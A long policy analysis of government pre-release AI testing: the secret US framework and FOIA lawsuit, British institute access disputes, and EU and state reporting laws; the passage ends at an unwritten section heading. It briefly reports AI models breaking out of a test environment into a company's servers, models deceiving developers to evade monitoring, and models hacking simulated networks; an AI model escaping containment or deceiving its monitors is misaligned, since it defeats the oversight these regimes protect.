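The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials, but the wording is not entirely clear on whether this means setting the threshold or judging each model. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, reads it as the director designating the models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA has deep expertise in hacking, but it also has its own uses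 for a model that hacks well.

Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Section 3 has no other provision for telling anyone outside the government what the tests found.

Under clause (b), the framework must let developers ask the government whether a model they are still building counts as a covered model. It must also let them give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early.

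The 30-day maximum is counted back from a model's release to partners, not to the public. If a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on 31 March, the government could have it from 1 March, and the public might not get it until May. Some accounts omit these details. The Next Web, for example, described the order as asking companies to submit models 30 days before release.

Government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the risk that somebody with authorised access steals or leaks the model. Limits on use matter because an agency that receives a model for testing could also use it in its own operations. The order leaves the details of these protections to the framework. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government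 in court, so a company whose model leaked would have to sue under a contract or a statute.

The order gives two purposes for trusted partners, secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, but no criteria for choosing the partners. An earlier section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that agencies might help obtain covered models.

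Under clause (c), section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. President Trump had dropped an earlier draft on 21 May, partly because of its longer review period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. The Next Web reported that the draft would have imposed a mandatory 90-day review.

The clause restricts only section 3, and the government has other powers. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to both models stopped worldwide within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Mythos 5 came back first for government-approved trusted partners only, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Developers would presumably consider this when deciding whether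 to join a voluntary scheme.

Section 3 sets no date, event or review for publishing anything, including test results, the names of covered models and the framework itself. The general rules on classification would at least give classified results an expiry date, but they wouldn't cover unclassified material.

### A framework that only the companies saw

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said the framework was finished by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not say what was in the final version, and said that its being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and the framework was unclassified but not public.

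The next day, officials went through the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, was less sure that the text was final.

The government had already been working with developers case by case. Forlini's examples include GPT-5.6, which came out on 9 July after OpenAI worked closely with officials, and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, which the government received before its release. The framework would make this kind of cooperation a standing procedure.

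Part of the framework leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited people briefed on the meetings, who said that it covers only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It left out open models, whose weights anyone can download, although The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that officials were considering adding them. Leaving them out is odd on safety grounds, because a developer cannot recall an open model after release. However, the Chinese open models that CAISI tested in July were well behind the best American ones at hacking.

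According to Axios, the framework is also supposed to specify the confidentiality, security and nondisclosure requirements that the order left open. Any rule on how long agencies may keep a model, or on when anyone may publish a result, would probably be in the framework.

### The request and the lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to four agencies: the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's full text, records naming the companies taking part in it or considered for it, and records of its legal authority. It also asked for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws.

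The group also asked the agencies to expedite its request. FOIA allows this when the requester's main business is informing the public and the public urgently needs to be informed about a government activity. Developers were releasing new models every few weeks, so the group argued that a late answer would describe decisions already made.

The cyber director's office replied on 17 August, citing "limited resources", and the group appealed the next day, according to the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026). Commerce and the Treasury did not answer. The cyber director's office processed 110 requests and received 13 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, and still had 144 overdue (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). At that pace, clearing the backlog would take about four months. But finding a seven-page document that the White House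 had just finished should not have taken long.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal court in Washington. In its motion for an injunction, it asked the judge to make the agencies finish their searches by 15 September and, by 30 September, hand over the records they could not lawfully withhold (Protect Democracy, 2026). Congress also had until 30 September to decide whether to renew the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relies on, which cover companies that share information about cyber threats.

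After the two sides negotiated, the group narrowed its request to four categories in a joint report to the court on 15 September: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of legal authority. The group dropped its request for lists of the participating companies. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a website that follows AI lawsuits.

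The cyber director's office replied on behalf of all four agencies on 30 October, a month after the date the group had wanted. It said it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. The refusal did not necessarily break that agreement, because agreeing to process a request does not normally waive the government's right to claim exemptions.

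### What the index lists

The letter came with a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington. A requester cannot easily dispute an exemption for a document that only the government has read, so the index gives the requester and the judge enough detail to assess each exemption without revealing the document's contents. Protect Democracy had also asked the agencies to state how much of each record was exempt and how that material was spread through it.

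The table follows Bot Mutiny's account of the index.

| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---:|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies (emails and one Commerce Department letter) | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The messages identify trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The first message predates the finished framework by more than a month, so officials were approving partners while the rules for doing so were still in draft. The index lists nothing described as GOLD EAGLE terms, although that was one of the four remaining categories.

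### How strong the exemptions are

The government claims three exemptions for the framework itself. Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified. According to Bot Mutiny, the letter says that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", which is close to the standard for Top Secret. But in August a White House official had referred to the framework as unclassified, and officials had gone through it with a group of companies.

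Both statements could be true. The official may have spoken imprecisely, the seven pages may include a classified threshold, or someone may have classified the document after August. President Obama's order on classification allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it under FOIA, but the head of the agency, the deputy or a designated senior official has to direct it, one document at a time. Judges usually defer to agencies on national security, so the August remark alone will probably not decide the case, but it gives the court a good reason to ask who classified the framework and when.

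Exemption 3 applies when another statute forbids disclosure. The letter relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. The Act would easily cover a developer's list of known flaws. It is harder to see how the Act could cover procedures that the government wrote, unless the framework repeats information from companies.

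Exemption 5 protects internal government papers. The letter cites it to withhold legal advice, discussions that came before a decision and communications with the president. The protection for discussions is a poor fit for a finished policy, because the Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies cannot use it to withhold the rules they actually apply. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own FOIA request for the framework. He told The Daily Signal that the cyber director's office and the other agencies do not have executive privilege.

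The president's privilege can cover papers that agencies hold, and final documents as well as drafts. However, in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected the privilege for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely so that agencies could carry it out. The government had shared the framework even more widely, with private companies.

The claim for the draft order is much stronger. The draft dates from between the abandoned signing on 21 May and the final order of 2 June, and it apparently includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Exemption 5 is meant to protect unsigned drafts containing legal advice. Surprisingly, the government cites this draft as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Either the agencies have no final legal opinion or their search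 did not find one. A truly voluntary scheme may not need much legal authority, since the companies consent to it, but the government does need some to stop a company from selling its model.

The government also claims Exemption 4 for the 28 messages, saying it chose the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. A customer list is a standard example of confidential business information, and rivals could use one. But the messages also record the government's choices, which no company supplied. The agencies could perhaps release the reasons for those choices and black out the names.

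FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government says none of the 60 pages contains such a part. This claim is hard to accept for the framework, which presumably repeats some of the published order, such as the ban on mandatory licensing. Classified documents also normally have a marking on each paragraph, so reviewers can see which paragraphs are unclassified.

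Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. The judge could read the 60 pages in private before deciding. Without a ruling or a change of policy, the wait could last until the records are 25 years old, when the protection for internal discussions ends.

### Secret rules and secret data

The White House has defended the secrecy by saying that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. There is a good case for hiding the test. If it were public, developers could train their models to pass it, and a hostile government could learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA and which it had not thought to check.

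Defenders of the secrecy have also said that the document is still evolving. This is a weak reason, since agencies often publish a draft and revise it later, as CAISI is doing with its testing guide.

Companies also need to trust the process, or they will not hand over unreleased models. They mainly need confidence that the government will protect those models, and publishing the protections would not weaken them. The nuclear regulator and the FAA both kept safety data confidential under terms available to the public.

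Most critics accept this distinction. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Protect Democracy wants to know the procedures, terms, participants and criteria for access, and says in its complaint that it is not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

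On 9 September, 28 groups made a similar argument in a letter to President Trump, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The groups ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets, to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework, but insisted that it disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also pointed out that Congress was working on AI legislation without being able to read the framework.

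The European Union publishes its criteria for sorting AI systems by risk, as Cooley notes, which shows that a government can run such a scheme with public criteria. The comparison is limited, though, because one of the European criteria is the amount of computing power used to train a model. Publishing that criterion does not help an attacker, but publishing a detailed test of hacking skill might.

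Secret rules make it easier for officials to favour some companies and harder for anyone to prove it. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its rivals can repair its systems first, and may find other profitable uses for the model. The public does not know how the government chooses the partners that get early access, and a company that is turned away may not find out why. In its request, Protect Democracy cited a Wall Street Journal report that Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies give to his political causes. This isn't evidence that a donation has affected any decision about an AI model, but outsiders can't rule that out without the criteria and the list of partners.

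Smaller developers have a more immediate problem, because those that have never seen the text can't tell whether their next model would count as state-of-the-art, or what protection it would get if they came forward. The three companies that commented on the draft had a chance to shape the rules and can now plan their launches around them. The 28 groups warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could strengthen those companies' hold on the market.

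In *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to the hidden procedures and also argues that the public cannot judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. Publishing the framework would not solve the second problem, because the benchmarks would still be classified. The government could let outside experts with security clearances examine the benchmarks and publish their general conclusions, or release old questions once they are too easy for newer models.

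The secrecy also affects safety work outside government. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent research groups published detailed accounts about six weeks later. Protect Democracy argues that the evaluators now working on this kind of failure cannot know whether the government's review tests for it. The government could say whether it does without disclosing the test.

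The hardest question is when to publish the partners' names. While a model is unreleased, thieves could use a list of the companies using it to work out where else to look for access. That danger largely passes once the model is on general sale. The government could publish the names then, unless a company showed that its customer list was still commercially sensitive. The government could publish the criteria for choosing partners now.

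## British testing and the sharing of model data between governments

Like CAISI, UK AISI tests American models before their release and depends on the developers' consent. The British institute began evaluating frontier systems in November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Most of the developers whose systems it tests are American. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two of them to keep new models from the British until American officials had reviewed them. It dropped the request in October.

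### Access by memorandum

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which has published memoranda of understanding with three developers. The earliest, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), contains the least about data. In it, Anthropic and DSIT agree to continue their research on AI capabilities and security risks, but it does not mention access to models before release. The only company data it mentions is Anthropic's Economic Index, a set of statistics on how people use its models.

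DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has a section on exchanging technical information. The work "may include" a new information-sharing programme, so OpenAI has not committed to any particular disclosure.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind went further and agreed to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" under a three-year agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). The two sides will also exchange more information about what frontier AI can do, including signs that progress is accelerating. The memorandum does not define "priority" or specify that access will come before release. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), the company announced that it would share proprietary models, data and ideas with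 the institute and publish joint reports with it.

Microsoft announced its agreements with the British and American testers at the same time. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, its work with UK AISI covers methods for testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. The announcement does not include the agreement's text.

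All three memoranda state that they are voluntary and not legally binding, so the British government could not enforce them in court if a developer stopped sending models. They also leave any binding agreements unaffected, so the parties may well have unpublished confidentiality contracts. Only the Google memorandum has a rule for handling data, and it concerns privacy law, which protects personal details rather than model weights or trade secrets. None of the three covers how long the institute may keep what it receives, when anyone must publish it, or whether Britain may pass it to an ally.

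### What the institute publishes

In February 2024, UK AISI said it would publish a selection of its evaluation results and leave out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It would also keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. The policy has no timetable for publishing what the institute leaves out.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* shows how the institute selects what to publish about a model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The report gives the model's success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, 73 per cent, and its results on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The institute also reported that the model failed to complete a second simulation,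 which focused on industrial control systems. It disclosed the computing budget and warned that the simulated networks had no active defenders.

The report omits the dates of the tests and the terms on which Anthropic gave access. It covers only hacking, so readers cannot tell whether the institute also tested the model's knowledge of biology or the strength of its safeguards. Security might justify saying nothing about biology, but it is harder to see why the dates should stay secret once Anthropic has announced the model. Without them, outsiders cannot work out how long the institute held the results.

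For a later evaluation, outsiders can work out a minimum delay between testing and publication. On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a better-defended simulated network, in every completed run. The Prime Minister saw the results before the public did. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before the announcement, and the company said the institute had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. If the published results came from that version, the institute published them at least two weeks after testing it.

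The institute published a good deal about Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time and cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs (15.4 hours and $168) and the conditions that made the test easier, such as disabled safeguards and the lack of a security team. The institute also disclosed that it had misconfigured a router, which gave the models a better starting position than intended.

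The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, published advice for organisations alongside the results. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A few weeks' wait is easy to defend if officials use it to prepare advice like this. The British results are useful to American readers too, because CAISI seems to have published no report devoted to an American model since officials reportedly restricted CAISI in June.

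### When a second government wants the data

In April 2024 UK AISI and its US counterpart, now CAISI, agreed to test models jointly and to share research insights and access to models, according to AISI. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* also lists staff exchanges. The announcements do not make clear whether a developer must agree before one institute gives the other its material, such as an unreleased model or a list of the model's known weaknesses.

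Other governments may also want the data. UK AISI considers informing policymakers in allied governments part of its work. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes a memorandum that Britain and Australia signed in May 2026 on sharing information about emerging AI capabilities and risks.

Originator control would require the source's consent, but a test report can have several sources. In this example, the list of weaknesses came from the developer. UK AISI produced the test scores, although they describe the developer's product. If CAISI had lent some classified test questions, the United States would control them. Britain would need the developer's permission to pass on the list and American permission to show the questions to Australia. Britain might be free to share the scores unless its contract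 with the developer forbade it. The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement was simpler in this respect because only the two governments had to consent.

A developer may have good reasons to refuse when one government asks to share the developer's data with another. Each new recipient is another place the data could be stolen from. The second government may also have powers over the company that the first lacks. For instance, CAISI belongs to the department that enforces American export controls, so a company might be more willing to admit a weakness to the British than to CAISI.

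Each government can avoid the problem by getting the material directly from the developer, as Britain and the United States do with Microsoft. The developer then knows which material each government has. But the two governments may repeat each other's work, and neither sees the other's findings unless they agree to exchange them. Sharing is much easier when anyone can use the model, as with the Chinese model Kimi K3, which the two institutes assessed jointly in July.

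Passing a document to an ally also brings it under a second country's disclosure law. British officials applying the commercial exemption in the Freedom of Information Act 2000 must weigh the public interest in disclosure, which FOIA's Exemption 4 does not require of American officials. A stronger British exemption covers information supplied in confidence by someone who could sue if officials released it. That exemption could protect a developer's list of weaknesses, but it does not normally cover results that UK AISI produced itself. Anyone in the world can make a request under the British Act, so a journalist whom CAISI turned down could ask the British government for the same report and might get a different answer.

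British classification markings such as "Secret" have no automatic expiry date, unlike most American ones. Departments must transfer records chosen for permanent preservation to the National Archives by the time the records are 20 years old, unless they get approval to keep them. The same report could therefore be due for release in one country years before the other.

### The White House request

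On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also refused to release the secret testing framework. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the administration official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model.

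A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Publicly, the British government said only that UK AISI was still working closely with Washington and both companies. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, according to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

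Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from UK AISI. The company said that the model was available only to certain American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September that the institute had not received the model, but pointed out that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model, though the other accounts name only Mythos 5.1. According to Mint, Anthropic was apparently following the request, but the company has not given this as its reason.

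The request gave the US government a veto that originator control would normally give to the companies, which had built the models and had been voluntarily sharing other models with the British. The government called it a request, but the companies had reason to worry about refusing after June's export controls on Anthropic's models. UK AISI could not rely on its memoranda because they were not binding.

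There is a reasonable case for giving American agencies a short head start. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is most useful to defenders before attackers have anything similar, and fewer recipients means fewer chances of a leak. But British hospitals and ministries run much of the same software and need to repair it too. UK AISI also has more money than CAISI and a stronger public record of finding flaws in these companies' models. If the American review took up most of the time before launch, UK AISI might have too little time to find a serious flaw.

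The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). Narayan was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

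UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's November release, which suggests that it has kept its access to OpenAI's models. The accounts of the reversal mention no written agreement, and they don't make clear whether American agencies still test first or whether Anthropic ever handed over Mythos 5.1.

### Thurnherr's proposal for sharing between institutes

More than a year before this dispute, Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a way to decide what the two institutes should give to the wider international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes would first ask whether sharing would do any good, for example by building trust or helping other institutes test models. They would then ask two questions about risk, first whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, and second whether it could advance AI capabilities, or harm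 national security if it leaked. If the answer to both risk questions is no, they would share the information. A clear yes to either would favour withholding it, and if the answers are unclear, they would decide case by case.

| Decision | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute; standards for testing and managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
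| Decide case by case | Early research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed test methods; test results once the model is released |
| Withhold from the network | Results before the model's release; access to unreleased models; model weights and other trade secrets; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

Under the proposal, pre-release test results are withheld until the model is released, and decisions about sharing them are then made case by case. Before release, competitors could learn from a leak what is coming. That risk is smaller afterwards, but an institute that shares results without the developer's agreement could still lose the developer's cooperation. The proposal does not require anyone to publish the results.

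In September, UK AISI wanted access to unreleased models. Thurnherr's proposal would withhold these from the network but allow the institutes to share them bilaterally with trusted allies, and Britain is an obvious candidate. The proposal therefore permits British access but gives no way to decide whether the United States should grant it.

The proposal also assumes that the institutes hold the information and make the decision. In September the companies held the models, and a White House office tried to decide who could have them. Thurnherr treats Britain and the United States as similarly placed because both have frontier AI companies, but the September request gave the United States control over Britain's access. Thurnherr does acknowledge that the proposal would need frequent revision as the institutes' access and their relations with companies changed.

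The official's reason for the request, that American systems had to be secured first, could justify making Britain wait for a limited time, but not keeping the models from UK AISI until they were released. A rule that gave American agencies a fixed head start and then let UK AISI test the models before release would have dealt with that concern and left the developer time to fix any flaws UK AISI found.

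## Confidential filings required by European and American state law

UK AISI nearly lost its early access to two American developers' models in September 2026 because the access depended on consent. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws that impose reporting duties on the developers of the most powerful models. These laws generally let a company publish a reduced version of what it knows. In Europe the authority receives the full version, but California's officials may see no more of a redacted document than the public does.

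### The European model report

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission can find out about a model before its training ends.

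These developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory writes a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. It includes:

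- a general description of the model's design, training, abilities and versions, and of how people use it;
- the company's reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- the methods and results of the risk assessment, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the safeguards and security measures;
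- any available reports from outside evaluators.

The samples let officials judge for themselves whether a test score means what the company claims, which outsiders can't do from a published score alone.

The company sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the European market. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The office doesn't have to approve the model first, so its staff may still be reading about a risk after customers have started using the model. For its most capable models, the company generally updates the report at least every six months, and sooner if events undermine its reasons for accepting the risks.

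The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except for any that national security law requires. If the NSA classified an American company's results under Executive Order 14409, the company might have to remove them from the European report, and the AI Office would not see the findings on hacking that most concerned the American government.

The company publishes only a summary, and only if and to the extent that this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. The company may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code sets no later date for publishing the rest.

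Incident reports have separate deadlines. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to health or property. It updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

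Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can send a developer a formal request for information that must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and mention the fines for a misleading answer. It can also test a model itself. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require the Commission to publish its requests or the companies' answers.

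### Confidentiality, access and archives in the European Union

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they receive. It protects trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security in particular. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the Union only if it has an agreement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The public terms of CAISI's and UK AISI's agreements contain nothing so specific.

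Article 78 also requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, and to delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Deletion reduces what a thief could steal from the AI Office, but it may also leave no records for historians.

A member of the public can still ask for a Model Report. A 2001 European regulation gives every citizen and resident of the Union the right to access the institutions' documents. The institution has 15 working days to answer and can extend this by another 15. It must refuse if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure, an exception that FOIA's Exemption 4 lacks.

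Medicines offer the closest precedent. In 2020 the European Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release most of a clinical study report over the objections of PTC Therapeutics, the company that had submitted it. The court did not accept that such reports are confidential as a class, so a company has to explain how releasing particular passages would harm it. AI developers could argue that Article 78 gives them stronger protection, and the Commission could add that a Model Report, unlike a drug trial report, helps attackers. Both are decent arguments for withholding descriptions of weaknesses, but they give less support for withholding the whole report.

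The institutions normally open their historical archives after 30 years, so a Model Report filed in 2026 could become public in 2056. Archivists sort the files within 15 years and may discard those of no lasting value. Passages whose release would still harm commercial interests can stay closed for longer. The 30-year date is the only fixed release date in the European system for a report that is kept after sorting and not deleted under Article 78, and it is too late to help anyone judge the model.

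### What SB 53 requires in California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The table lists the main disclosures that California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires of them.

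| Document | When | Who receives it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days | Everyone | The text, with redactions |
| Report on a new model | At or before release | Everyone | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, with redactions |
| Critical incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised totals once a year |
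| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

An incident report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether the company was using the model internally, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A European final report also has to explain the cause, which other developers would need to know to avoid the same failure.

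Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

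A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of a specified kind, such as an unsupervised cyberattack, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a thief copied a model's weights without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category, even though it could never get the copy back. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators amended the bill to limit some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments also replaced public disclosure of assessments of internally used models with confidential summaries.

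The law doesn't specify what those summaries should contain. Charnock and colleagues find the same gap in the European Code, which calls for a description of how a company uses its model internally but doesn't specify the level of detail. They propose that developers report how long their internal models work without human direction, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. Regulators could use this information to compare companies. A company that decided for itself what to report could comply while leaving out the most revealing facts.

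SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and protected reports from employees from the California Public Records Act. The legislature justified this by saying that such documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a report while a flaw remains unfixed. But the exemption covers every report in full and has no end date, so it also applies to harmless accounts of old failures.

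California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. Copies sent to the federal government would fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), because California exempts the reports only from its own public records law.

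The public receives this information as an annual report with anonymised and combined figures. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of official reports, gives the first due date as 1 January 2027. Anonymity will be hard with so few developers, since readers could easily match a description to a company already in the news. Officials might respond by publishing only totals, which would avoid identifying anyone but leave other developers with very little to learn from.

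California might also stop receiving incident reports altogether. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer can then comply with that rule instead. The federal rule need not require developers to send anything to California. If a developer chose to follow it, that developer's incidents could be missing from the state's annual totals.

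### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The final version gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident once they determine that it has occurred, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the developers. Charnock and colleagues list RAISE with SB 53 and the European Code among the regimes that require private reports to regulators about internal use.

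A 72-hour report reaches officials while they can still help contain the damage, although the company may not yet know the cause. California's 15-day deadline allows time for a better explanation. A law could provide for both an early report and a fuller one later, as the European Code does.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which provides for audits. An auditor can read the full version of a document that the public sees only in part, and can check whether the company does what it promised there. How much an audit achieves depends on what the auditor is asked to check. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) describes an earlier Illinois bill under which the auditor would have checked every year whether the developer followed its own safety protocol and, to a lesser extent, whether the protocol met the bill's requirements, including those on redaction.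 Hattingh, a legal scholar at Yale, doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle a trade secret dispute.

### An invented break-in under both systems

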